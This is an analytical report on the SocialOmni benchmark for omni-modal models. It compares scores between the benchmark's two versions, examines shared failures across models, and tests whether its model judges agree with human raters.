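The first version makes a stronger claim, that "perception and generation abilities do not correlate". Its evidence is that Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scored 54.60% on speaker attribution but only 18.06 on response quality, while GPT-4o scored 36.75% and 69.64.

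Contrasts like this can occur even when two abilities are related. Across all eleven models, the correlation between speaker and quality scores is about 0.24, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.42 to 0.74. The data are compatible with a moderate negative relationship, no relationship, or a fairly strong positive one. The interval includes 0.68, the median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. With eleven models, a correlation has to be about 0.60 or larger, in either direction, to differ clearly from zero. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because four of the models are Geminis and three are Qwens, and models from one family are not independent evidence.

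In the first version, turn entry correlated with speaker attribution at about 0.72 and with response quality at about 0.65. Models with good timing thus tended to do well on the other two abilities, which fits the argument for a single total. In the revised version, these correlations drop to about 0.20 and 0.31. The correlation between speaker attribution and response quality hardly changes, at 0.26, and is still too uncertain to settle the question.

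### The revised results

The next table gives each model's score in the first version, then in the revised one. The quality scores in both versions are averages over only the replies the models gave.

| Model | Input in the revised version | Speaker attribution (%) | Turn entry (%) | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Transcript and frames | 36.75 → 35.05 | 46.89 → 50.50 | 69.64 → 76.50 |
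| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frames only | 44.69 → 39.90 | 55.67 → 52.50 | 72.32 → 12.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Frames only | 47.03 → 33.70 | 61.50 → 55.50 | 85.08 → 21.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Frames only | 53.23 → 48.10 | 61.06 → 49.50 | 79.08 → 17.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Frames only | 64.99 → 45.40 | 67.31 → 52.00 | 81.77 → 25.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Sound and video | 69.25 → 74.65 | 63.64 → 58.00 | 45.57 → 42.59 |
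| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | Sound and video | 54.60 → 67.65 | 46.41 → 56.00 | 18.06 → 64.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Sound and video | 36.75 → 40.95 | 57.42 → 60.50 | 66.15 → 33.14 |
| OmniVinci | Sound and video | 35.86 → 29.75 | 41.63 → 64.50 | 55.86 → 38.52 |
| VITA-1.5 | Sound and video | 36.95 → 32.05 | 43.37 → 65.50 | 12.49 → 49.93 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | Sound and video | 25.65 → 22.45 | 46.88 → 36.50 | 27.27 → 19.27 |

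Between the first version and the revised one, Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies went from the best of any model to some of the worst. VITA-1.5's quality score quadrupled, rising from the lowest of the eleven models to the third highest. On turn entry, OmniVinci and VITA-1.5 went from the two lowest scores to the two highest.

Across the eleven models, the correlation between the first and revised scores is about 0.83 for speaker attribution, −0.14 for turn entry and −0.42 for response quality. A model's first score therefore helps predict its revised score for speaker attribution, but not for the other two measures.

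Merging the scores into a total doesn't solve the problem. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking ranked ninth by equally weighted mean in the first version, at 39.7, and ranks first in the revised one, at 62.8, even though it leads on no single ability. If the joint score replaces conditional quality in the revised mean, Qwen3-Omni comes first instead.

### What changed between the versions

The two papers describe the test differently in several ways:

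| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Raw video and sound for every model | Sound and video for six models, frames without sound for the four Geminis, a transcript and frames for GPT-4o |
| Turn-entry question | "Is it your turn to speak now?", once a second until the model says yes | Whether a participant, identified by a visible description, should start speaking at one fixed moment |
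| Replies that judges grade | Every reply that follows a yes | Only replies at proper openings |
| Lowest grade | 25 | 0 |
| Missing or unreadable answers | Wrong on the speaker questions | Wrong on speaker and turn-entry questions |
| Turn-entry items | 209 | 200 |

In the revised version, the four Gemini models ran through a relay, an intermediate service that passed on still frames from the video but no audio, so they had to write the next line of a conversation they could not hear. Xie and colleagues accordingly call these results "visual-only baselines". The limitation came from the relay, since *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tested Gemini models with direct audio input. The revised scores are therefore very weak evidence of how well Gemini converses.

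It is unclear whether the Gemini models received sound in the first version. According to the paper, every model did. But in the project's instructions, where Xie and colleagues present the first set of results, all hosted models use a single type of interface, which could have had the same limitation. Gemini 3 Pro's first speaker score of 64.99% suggests that it received some information about the words. A model with only pictures would have to guess the words and would score about 50%, unless captions or the context revealed them.

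GPT-4o's input is easier to interpret. A speech recogniser transcribed the audio, and the model received the transcript and video frames. It was effectively part of a cascade, so it could not use anyone's tone of voice. Its weak speaker score could reflect that loss as much as any weakness of the model. Its strong replies suggest a transcript contains most of what a model needs to continue these conversations.

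The prompts also changed. The turn-entry prompt in the first paper calls the model "a conversation participant" without specifying which one. In a clip with three people, it may be one person's turn to speak and not another's, so a model could give a sensible answer about the wrong person. The revised version removes this ambiguity by describing the participant.

### Were the changes as large as they look?

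The timing rule may have changed less than the descriptions suggest. In the test described in the first paper, the model decides once a second whether to speak, and its entry is then classified as early, on time or late. But the published scores fit a simpler test with one yes-or-no decision per clip. GPT-4o's accuracy of 46.89%, precision of 70.37% and recall of 28.57% are exactly what it would get if 133 of 209 clips had a proper opening and it answered yes on 54 clips, 38 of them correctly.

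The "early" and "late" rates fit this explanation too. Gemini 3 Pro's late rate of 27.4% equals 57 missed openings out of 208 clips, and its early rate of 5.3% equals 11 wrong decisions to speak out of the same 208. The same arithmetic reproduces the paper's rates for GPT-4o, OmniVinci, Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5. "Late" therefore seems to mean only that the model's output at an opening was "no", and the model might have spoken a second later or never.

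This weakens the first paper's comments on timing. For example, the paper reports that replies are worse when the model enters very late, because it has missed the relevant context. If the late cases were missed openings, there were no late replies to judge.

The grading scale probably didn't change much either. The first paper gives 25 as the lowest grade, but VITA-1.5 averaged 12.49, so some replies must have scored below 25. The paper's examples include replies that received 0, and the instructions from Xie and colleagues list 0 as a possible grade.

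Missing answers made a clearer difference for at least one model. The first paper gives OmniVinci's speaker accuracy as 35.86% in the main results and 15.15% in an appendix. Both figures are consistent with 303 correct answers, out of 845 questions in the main results and 2,000 in the appendix. The main results therefore seem to have left out more than half of the questions for OmniVinci, despite the paper's rule that unreadable answers count as wrong. If so, the revised score of 29.75% may be a large improvement on 15.15%, not the decline shown in the table.

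### Why no single cause explains the differences

The loss of sound probably contributed to Gemini's poor replies in the revised version, but the prompts, the set of replies that judges graded and the number of items also changed. Isolating the effect of sound would require running the same Gemini model on the same items with and without sound, keeping everything else the same.

Sound also can't explain the changes in the open-weight models. According to both papers, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5 received sound and video, but their quality scores changed by 47, −33 and 37 points, respectively. Even among the six models with sound and video in the revised version, the correlation between the first and revised quality scores is about −0.43. Something else must have had a large effect, unless the first paper described the inputs incorrectly.

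Differences like these are a known problem in testing omni-modal models. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) found that benchmarks with identical names gave different scores when the software running the models or the prompt settings changed. Results varied far less when a single automatic grader scored the same predictions. Because a score depends on the prompt, interface and grading method as well as the model, anyone comparing two models needs to know that the other three were the same.

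The revised version is the better guide because it discloses the interfaces, identifies the participant and counts missing answers as wrong. Its most reliable comparisons are among the six models that received both sound and video. Of these, Qwen3-Omni scores highest on speaker attribution, VITA-1.5 on turn entry and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking on conditional quality.

Two of the original findings still hold in the revised version. No model is best at everything, although most of the leaders have changed, and Qwen3-Omni still leads on speaker attribution. The revised comparison with Gemini is unfair because Gemini had no sound, but Qwen3-Omni also led in the first version, when Gemini's scores were much higher.

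### When the speaker is hard to see

Xie and colleagues also divide the speaker questions by how easy it is to see who is talking. The speaker is clearly visible in 1,725 of them. The other 275 include reaction shots, off-screen speech and partly hidden faces.

In the revised version, ten of the eleven models did worse on the harder group. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest drop, from 46.78% on the visible group to 36.73% on the harder one. Qwen3-Omni dropped only from 75.25% to 70.91%. The exception was VITA-1.5, which scored 4.58 points higher on the harder group.

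Most of these gaps could be due to chance. With only 275 questions in the harder group, a gap has to be about 6 points to be distinguished from chance. Only the gaps for Gemini 3 Pro (10.06), Gemini 3 Flash (9.39) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.63) are that large. None of these models had sound, so when the picture didn't show the speaker, they had no voice to go by. The gaps may therefore reflect the missing sound more than any general difficulty with camera cuts.

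In the paper's first version, which suggested that the model's more deliberate reasoning might interfere with the use of immediate cues, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scored 5.9 points higher on the harder questions. In the revised version, it scored 5.1 points lower on them. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, so the first may not have needed an explanation.

Even a large gap would not prove that hiding the speaker caused the errors, because the two groups contain different clips. The harder ones may also have more speakers or faster exchanges. Xie and colleagues give the same caution in the revised version.

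### Simple rules that match the models

For turn entry, the revised version adds some very simple baselines. One always answers yes. Another answers yes after a pause of a certain length, without any understanding of the conversation.

| Rule or model | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Always no | 36.00 | 26.47 |
| Always yes | 64.00 | 39.02 |
| Random answers | 54.00 | 53.21 |
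| Yes after 0.2 seconds of silence | 62.00 | 47.92 |
| Yes after 0.5 seconds of silence | 63.50 | 53.97 |
| Yes after 1 second of silence | 63.50 | 57.15 |
| GPT-4o | 50.50 | 49.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.50 | about 57.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | 65.50 | about 55 |
| OmniVinci | 64.50 | about 62 |

The approximate figures follow from the accuracy and coverage that Xie and colleagues report.

Always answering yes is more accurate than nine of the eleven models. VITA-1.5 got only three more decisions right out of 200, and OmniVinci only one more, differences far too small to be meaningful. Always answering yes probably beat most models on the first version too. If 133 of that version's 209 items were openings, this strategy would have scored 63.64%, the same as Qwen3-Omni and lower than only Gemini 3 Pro.

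Always answering yes scores poorly on macro-F1, but the one-second pause rule still beats nine of the eleven models on this metric. Only OmniVinci and Qwen2.5-Omni score higher, and Qwen2.5-Omni does so by a trivial margin. The comparison slightly favors the one-second rule because it is the best of the three pause rules. The half-second rule beats only about half of the models.

The pause rule also does poorly at the task, giving the answer "yes" at 47 of the 72 moments when the person should have stayed silent. Many of these moments probably fall in pauses within a turn, like Tom's while he thinks of the restaurant's name. Understanding the words should help a model recognise such pauses, so it is disappointing that most of the models did no better overall than the pause rule, which only detects silence.

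GPT-4o's low macro-F1 is misleading in a different way. The score is close to the average for coin flips, but GPT-4o could, to some extent, tell good moments to speak from bad ones. When it said yes, it was right 39 times out of 49, or about 80%, compared with 64% for a model that spoke at random. However, it spoke too rarely. A prompt change might fix that more easily than it could fix VITA-1.5's failure to stay quiet when it should.

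The ranking also depends on how many of the moments are openings. In the test, 64% are, but an assistant in a group conversation should probably be silent at most moments. VITA-1.5 was right at 88% of the openings and 25% of the other moments, while GPT-4o was right at 30% of the openings and 86% of the other moments. If only one moment in five were an opening and these rates stayed the same, VITA-1.5's accuracy would fall to about 38% and GPT-4o's would rise to about 75%. The two would be equally accurate if slightly more than half of the moments were openings.

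### Different clips, and older models

The joint score covers only turn entry and response quality, because the speaker questions use a separate set of items. VITA-1.5 scored 32% on the speaker questions, so if the two sets were equally difficult, it could get all three right in at most 32% of cases. That limit may not hold, because the sets may differ in difficulty and a reply may not depend on the fact that a speaker question tests.

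The fixed clips also don't measure how quickly a model responds live. A model can take ten seconds to decide that it should speak now and still get full marks. Xie and colleagues state in the revised version that the test measures neither delay nor the ability to follow a continuous conversation.

All the scores are for fairly old models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other ten from 2025. Later benchmarks such as *OmniVChat* (2026) and *EvaOmni* (2026) cite SocialOmni but use their own questions to score newer models.

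The improvement from newer models varies across those benchmarks. In *EvaOmni*, which tests reasoning about sound and video, Qwen3-Omni answered 25.2% of the questions correctly and the newer Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash 58.2%. But in *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash scored 34.2 overall, slightly below Qwen3-Omni's 35.7. In *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistant-style interaction, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored about the same as Qwen3-Omni overall (51.6 against 51.2) but well above it on proactive responses (61.0 against 50.0). A newer model could therefore do much better than its predecessor on one part of SocialOmni and no better on another.

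## Telling shared failures from one model's weakness

When a model gets a SocialOmni question wrong, its developer needs to know whether other models get it wrong too. A failure by only one model probably comes from its training or settings, while a failure by every model may come from a gap in how developers build all such models, or from a fault in the question. The first version of the SocialOmni paper examines cases where most models fail and calls them "systemic bottlenecks". But most of these models answer most speaker questions wrongly, so on many questions most of them would fail together by coincidence. Before calling a failure shared, a tester has to work out how often the models would fail together if their errors were unrelated.

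### Counting the cases that every model fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) counts the cases that every available system gets wrong and compares that count with the number expected if the systems erred independently. Under independence, the share of cases that all of them fail is the product of their error rates.

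*HAPI*, an audit by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), ran eleven datasets through commercial AI services. On one dataset of about 2,000 spoken commands, speech services from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would be expected to fail on 2.7% of the commands, or about 53. They all failed on 12.9%, or about 258. The other ten datasets, which covered speech, text and images of faces, also had more joint failures than independence would produce.

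The same calculation works for SocialOmni. In the revised version, the eleven models' error rates on the speaker questions range from 25.35% for Qwen3-Omni to 77.55% for Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Multiplying all eleven rates gives 0.13%, so if the models' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than three of the 2,000 questions to be missed by every model. Eight or more such questions would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. There can be at most 507, because Qwen3-Omni answered the rest correctly.

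Neither version of the paper reports the count. Xie and colleagues instruct the project's users to keep their results out of version control, and the instructions list no file of answers by question. The revised paper describes a stored snapshot that includes each model's answer to each question, and anyone who has it could find the count in minutes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) urge testers to publish such answers alongside total scores, because totals alone don't show whether two models fail on the same questions.

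A shared failure is one that occurs across models of different origin more often than expected from their separate error rates, whatever the cause.

### Why unrelated models fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea with 27 separately written versions of one program and a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

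Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown why this can happen even if the teams never share a mistake or an idea. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The probability that two independently written programs both fail is then the average of θ² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the independence baseline. The second is above zero whenever inputs differ in difficulty.

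Differences in difficulty between moments can greatly increase how often assistants fail together. Suppose three assistants each make the wrong decision at 20% of moments in a conversation. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together at 0.8% of moments. But if a quarter of the moments are hard, perhaps because they are noisy, each assistant might fail at 65% of those and 5% of the rest, which is still 20% overall. Assuming failures are independent within each group, all three would then fail together at 6.9% of moments, more than eight times as often.

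Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data. To reproduce the joint failures, about a quarter of the cases had to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider quite extreme. They suspect that difficulty only partly explains the joint failures. In one set of face images, joint failures were more common where ten human annotators disagreed about the emotion, but the services also failed together on some images that nearly all the annotators labelled the same way.

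They chose not to correct their main count for difficulty, because a case that is hard for one kind of system, or one person, may be easy for another. This makes sense from a user's point of view, since someone whose voice no assistant can recognise is shut out whatever the reason. Developers, however, need to know the reason, because a better microphone might fix the noisy cases but not the others.

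Two models can also fail on the same items because they share an answering habit. On turn entry in the revised SocialOmni results, GPT-4o made 99 wrong decisions out of 200 and Gemini 3 Pro made 96, so they would make about 48 joint errors if their errors were independent. But both models rarely say yes, so both miss most of the openings. Even if their errors were independent within the 128 openings and within the 72 other moments, they would make about 62 joint errors. GPT-4o and VITA-1.5 have opposite habits, and the same calculation gives them about 18 joint errors, compared with 34 when it uses only their overall error rates. A tester should calculate the baseline separately for openings and other moments.

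### Finding one model's weakness

A low score on a group of questions isn't enough to show that a model has a particular weakness there. The model may be weak in general, or the questions may be hard for every model. Test designers often separate these two effects with a formula:

logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Each model has one ability and each question one difficulty, both estimated from the whole table of right and wrong answers. The logit is the ability minus the difficulty, so a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A model has a model-specific weakness if it does worse on some group of questions than expected from its ability and their difficulty.

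The speaker questions can illustrate this roughly, using two groups of questions instead of individual ones. Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped the most when the speaker was hard to see. The other ten models' odds of answering correctly fell by about 16% on average, and the same fall would have brought Gemini 3 Pro's score to about 42%. It scored nearly 6 points lower than that, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so there is only weak evidence that its drop was worse than the other models'.

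VITA-1.5 is the clearer exception. Based on the other models, it should have scored about 27% on the harder questions, but it scored 36%. The 9-point difference is larger than the margin of error of about 6 points. This strength is specific to VITA-1.5 and easy to overlook because its total speaker score is among the lowest.

The formula doesn't account for guessing, and a model that guesses among four options still gets about 25% right. Weak models therefore have less room to get worse, which makes the harder group look easier than it is for strong models. The formula also can't identify the cause of a shared failure, because it assigns a very high difficulty to any question that every model gets wrong, whether the recording was noisy, the answer key was wrong or all the models had the same flaw.

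### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Which wrong answers the models choose can provide more evidence. If they are guessing because a question is too hard, their wrong answers should be scattered, but if something misleads them all in the same way, they should tend to choose the same wrong option.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice results for text models:

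| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only one of the two with architecture data. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

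Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models might each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 36% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 5%, so they would agree on 41%. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

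Goel and colleagues applied the similarity measure to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity increased with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend. This is some evidence that capable models have come to share blind spots, but it isn't conclusive, because the few questions that strong models still get wrong may include a larger share with tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys.

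Models that get a question wrong can agree closely on the wrong answer even when another model gets it right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models with the right answer were sometimes outvoted. In such a case, a developer has good reason to study the models that succeed.

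Agreement on a wrong answer is harder to interpret in SocialOmni. On the speaker questions, some wrong options are more likely to be chosen than others. A model that understood the words but could not match voices to faces would often choose an option with the right words and the wrong speaker. GPT-4o, which worked from a transcript without the voices, could choose the same option for a different reason, so the two models could need different fixes. Each turn-entry question has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree, and a tester learns nothing from their agreement.

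### SocialOmni's four failure patterns

The first version of the paper describes four patterns of failure:

- The model chooses the person whose face is on screen, although someone else is speaking.
- It gets the words right but credits them to the wrong person.
- It treats a pause as the end of a turn.
- It gives a generic reply that suits the topic but not the situation.

A single mistake can fit both speaker patterns, as when an assistant attributes Maya's allergy to Tom because Tom is on camera. To tell the patterns apart, a tester would need to know which wrong option the model chose and who was visible at the time. Total scores don't help much. In the revised version, nine of the eleven models scored below the 50% a model would get by judging the words correctly and guessing the speaker, so they must have either misjudged the words fairly often or chosen the wrong person more often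 than chance.

The totals are more informative about pauses, because they show that not all the models tend to speak too soon. At the 72 moments when the person should have stayed silent, VITA-1.5 wrongly said yes 54 times, Qwen2.5-Omni 38 times, Qwen3-Omni 37 times and OmniVinci 33 times. These four had higher error rates at those moments than at openings, while the other seven did worse at openings. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, wrongly said yes only 9 times but missed 87 of the 128 openings. Even for the first four, the totals don't show that pauses caused the errors. Showing that would require comparing their errors at moments with and without a pause.

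The first version illustrates the patterns with three example cases, which turn out to be quite different kinds of failure.

In the speaker example, the question is who speaks between the fifth and seventh seconds of a clip. The correct answer is the man on the right, who says "That's so true" while a close-up of the person on the left dominates the picture. Every model that Xie and colleagues checked got this wrong, so it comes closest to a shared failure. They attribute the error to the prominent face. But GPT-4o chose option C, Qwen3-Omni chose A and several Gemini models chose D. One of these three options names the correct man with the wrong words, so at least one model or family identified the speaker but misjudged what he said, which the prominent face doesn't explain.

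In the turn-entry example, a woman is listing items and pauses after "orange juice" and "a grapefruit". The question is whether she should start speaking at that moment, and the correct answer is no because her turn is still going on. Four Gemini models answered yes and GPT-4o answered no. This looks like a weakness of one family, or of the way the testers connected to it. If the Gemini models received no sound, as in the revised version, they could not have mistaken her pause for the end of a turn. GPT-4o's correct answer is also weak evidence that it detected the unfinished list. Its first-version scores imply that it answered no on about three-quarters of the clips, so it would probably have been right here anyway.

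In the reply example, a conversation about a loan, one person is uncomfortable about asking family for help. The human-written reply is "I understand your feelings about it, Richard." GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote about finding another way or another solution, Gemini 3 Flash wrote "But what are we going to do?", and all four scored 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human reply and scored 100. The four failed replies, from models by two developers, address the problem rather than the feeling, which suggests a common tendency. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's success shows that the tendency isn't built into the whole Gemini family. The zeros may also be too harsh, since a friend could naturally ask whether there is another way.

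Model judges could hide a shared failure of this kind if they have the same tendency. Kim and colleagues used models as judges without an answer key and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. SocialOmni's judges can see the human reply, which probably reduces the problem. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro were two of the three judges in the first version, and their own replies about the loan still scored 0.

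### People and models on the hardest questions

If people can answer the questions that defeat every model, then noise or ambiguity is a less likely explanation. The first version makes this comparison on a selected set of challenging questions:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker attribution | 72.5% | 1.25% |
| Turn entry | 80% | 12.5% |

Much of the large gap between the models' scores and people's comes from how the questions were chosen. Xie and colleagues picked questions because models fail on them, so the models were bound to score badly. Their scores are far below the 25% and 50% that random guessing would give. If twelve models guessed at random on 2,000 four-option questions, there would be about 63 questions that all twelve got wrong. A tester could collect 40 of those and report that the models scored 0% while people scored 72.5%, without learning anything about what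 the models find difficult. Choosing questions that people had failed would produce a gap in the other direction.

The human scores show that people can answer most of these questions from the clips. They are informative because, as far as the paper describes, nobody chose the questions to be easy for people. But the sample may be small. The paper reports 200 questions for each ability, while its significance figures match 40 speaker questions and 20 turn-entry questions. At those smaller sizes, the human scores would correspond to 29 and 16 right answers, with 95% intervals of roughly 57 to 84% and 58 to 92%.

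The same figures give a rough lower limit for the missing count of questions that every model fails. The paper's analysis of the speaker questions covers 12 models. If 1.25% is their average over 40 questions, they gave only six right answers in total, so at least 34 questions were missed by all 12. With 200 questions, the minimum would be 170. If the models' errors were independent, their actual error rates would lead to only one or two such questions in the whole benchmark. Selection can't explain this excess, because every model would have missed those questions whether or not anybody had picked them out. SocialOmni therefore probably contains shared failures, provided the average covers all 12 models and their original answers.

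It is less clear that the models all rely on silence. Xie and colleagues found that people tended to do better on the turn-entry questions that models did worse on, with a correlation of −0.47. They take this as a sign that models respond to brief silences while people follow the meaning. But they deliberately included pauses within unfinished turns, and a set with many questions likely to mislead models can produce a negative correlation even if people and models find the same questions hard in the benchmark as a whole.

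A fairer comparison would use some of the models to choose the hard questions, then test models from other developers on them. If those models also scored far below people, the way the questions were chosen could not explain the gap.

### Checks before calling a failure shared

Wrong answer keys are the simplest alternative explanation, and agreement among models can help find them. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at 37 models on a text benchmark of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and six of the seven had a faulty key or more than one correct option. The models agreed less on the other 153, and Bradley considers faulty questions exceptional. Still, a tester should recheck the key first when nearly every model gives the same "wrong" answer. In SocialOmni, the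 questions to recheck include those that people also missed and those on which the annotators first disagreed. Before senior reviewers intervened, the annotators agreed on 94.2% of the labels for the speaker questions and 91.8% of those for turn entry and replies.

Models tested through the same interface can fail together because of that interface. For example, the Gemini models' joint errors in the revised version may be due more to the soundless relay than to the models themselves. An ambiguous prompt can also affect every model in the test. Rerunning the failed questions with a different prompt or through another interface would show whether the models still fail.

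Related models also inflate the apparent agreement. Seven of the eleven SocialOmni models are Geminis or Qwens, so a failure shared by seven models might involve only two developers. One remedy is to keep only each developer's model with the best speaker score, which leaves six. If errors were independent, all six would miss about 63 of the 2,000 speaker questions, while all eleven would miss fewer than three. A developer's name isn't always a reliable guide to a model's origin, though. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement linking the two.

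The number of questions that every model fails depends on which models are tested, even if the models are unrelated. Adding a model can only reduce that number, and one strong model may remove most of the shared failures. If the models failed independently, we would expect all of them to fail about 3 of the same SocialOmni questions, or about 32 without Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking. A tester who calls a failure shared should therefore name the models and their dates.

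Newer models won't necessarily fix shared failures first. Chen and colleagues tested the commercial services over three years, and Toups and colleagues used those results to see what happened when one service improved. Cases that all the other services failed made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only about 10% of its improvement. For example, Amazon's service for judging the tone of reviews corrected 78 cases that every service had failed, but began to fail on 78 others that its competitors already got wrong. Its accuracy rose, but the number of reviews that every service got wrong stayed the same.

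## Human ratings of responses, and what users mind

SocialOmni's response-quality scores come from three model judges. In the revised version, these are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, which are also among the models being tested. Xie and colleagues audited the judges by giving them replies known to be right or wrong and by comparing their grades with people's.

### What the judges can recognise

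Each judge receives the conversation so far and the human-written line, with instructions to accept other replies that would fit equally well.

The three judge models often give the same reply different grades. Their grades correlate at 0.73 for GPT-4o and Qwen3-Omni, 0.59 for Gemini and Qwen3-Omni, and 0.51 for GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o's and Gemini's grades differ by 28 points on average, which is more than one step on the five-step scale. Averaging the three grades hides most of this disagreement. The ranking depends little on any single judge, since leaving one out moves no model by more than one rank, but all three could still be wrong in the same direction.

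Xie and colleagues tested whether the judges can tell a fitting reply from an unfitting one by giving them 236 genuine continuations and 256 shuffled ones taken from other conversations. They measured AUC, the probability that a random genuine continuation gets a higher grade than a random shuffled one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges' average grade had an AUC of 0.99 when they could see the human line. Without it, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.53, depending on which judges did the grading.

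The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that can see the human line only has to compare the other line with it. The failure without the human line is more surprising, because a judge that followed the conversation should still reject many shuffled lines, such as a remark about a loan in a conversation about breakfast. Lines that fit almost anywhere, such as "That's so true", can hardly explain all of the failure, but a fault in how the control was run might.

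In either case, the audit gives no evidence that the judges can recognise a good reply by themselves. The response-quality score may therefore largely measure how close a reply comes to what one person happened to write. The score is still useful, because a reply close to a good human line is probably good too. But when a reply differs from the human line, a judge might mark it down even though it fits, or accept it just because it sounds plausible. The control also provides little evidence about whether judges can make finer distinctions, such as whether a reply deserves 50 or 75.

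### What people thought of the same replies

For the second check, three people graded 200 replies from ten of the eleven models, all except GPT-4o, on the same scale and without knowing which model had written each reply. The raters agreed closely, and the reliability of their average was 0.925, so noise in their ratings can explain little of any disagreement with the judges.

The human and model averages correlated at 0.619 across individual replies (95% interval 0.49 to 0.73) and at 0.817 across the ten models' average scores. The second figure is higher because when a judge is too harsh on one reply and too generous on the next, the errors cancel out in a model's average. Errors that always favour the same model don't cancel out, and there seems to be one large case of this.

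People gave VITA-1.5's replies an average of 10.92, ranking it ninth of the ten models, while the judges gave the same replies 41.67, ranking it third. Without VITA-1.5, the correlation between human and judge averages across models rises from 0.82 to about 0.97, so the judges' averages are a good substitute for human ones for the other nine.

The discrepancy matters because VITA-1.5 has the highest joint score (quality times coverage) in the revised results. Xie and colleagues don't recalculate that score with the human ratings. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives each model's human rating times its coverage. For VITA-1.5, 10.92 × 88.28% is 9.6.

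| Model | Replies rated by people | People's average | Judges' average, same replies | Published joint score | Joint score with people's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 19 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 30.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 23 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| OmniVinci | 25 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 27.1 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25 | 32.3 | 34.0 | 22.5 | 22.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 29 | 10.9 | 41.7 | 44.1 | 9.6 |
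| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 | 26.1 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 15.6 | 20.8 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 11 | 10.6 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

VITA-1.5 falls from first to fifth of these ten, and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking takes the lead. The other scores barely change.

People rated only 29 of VITA-1.5's 113 replies, and these may have been worse than usual, since the judges gave them an average of 41.67, compared with 49.93 for all 113. Adding that difference to the human average would raise the joint score only to about 17. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. With an average this low on a scale from 0 to 100, the margin of error for 29 replies is at most about 12 points, and VITA-1.5 would need an average of about 33 to match Qwen3-Omni-Thinking. The order of the top three is much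 less certain, because their scores are within four points of one another and people rated only 19 to 25 replies from each.

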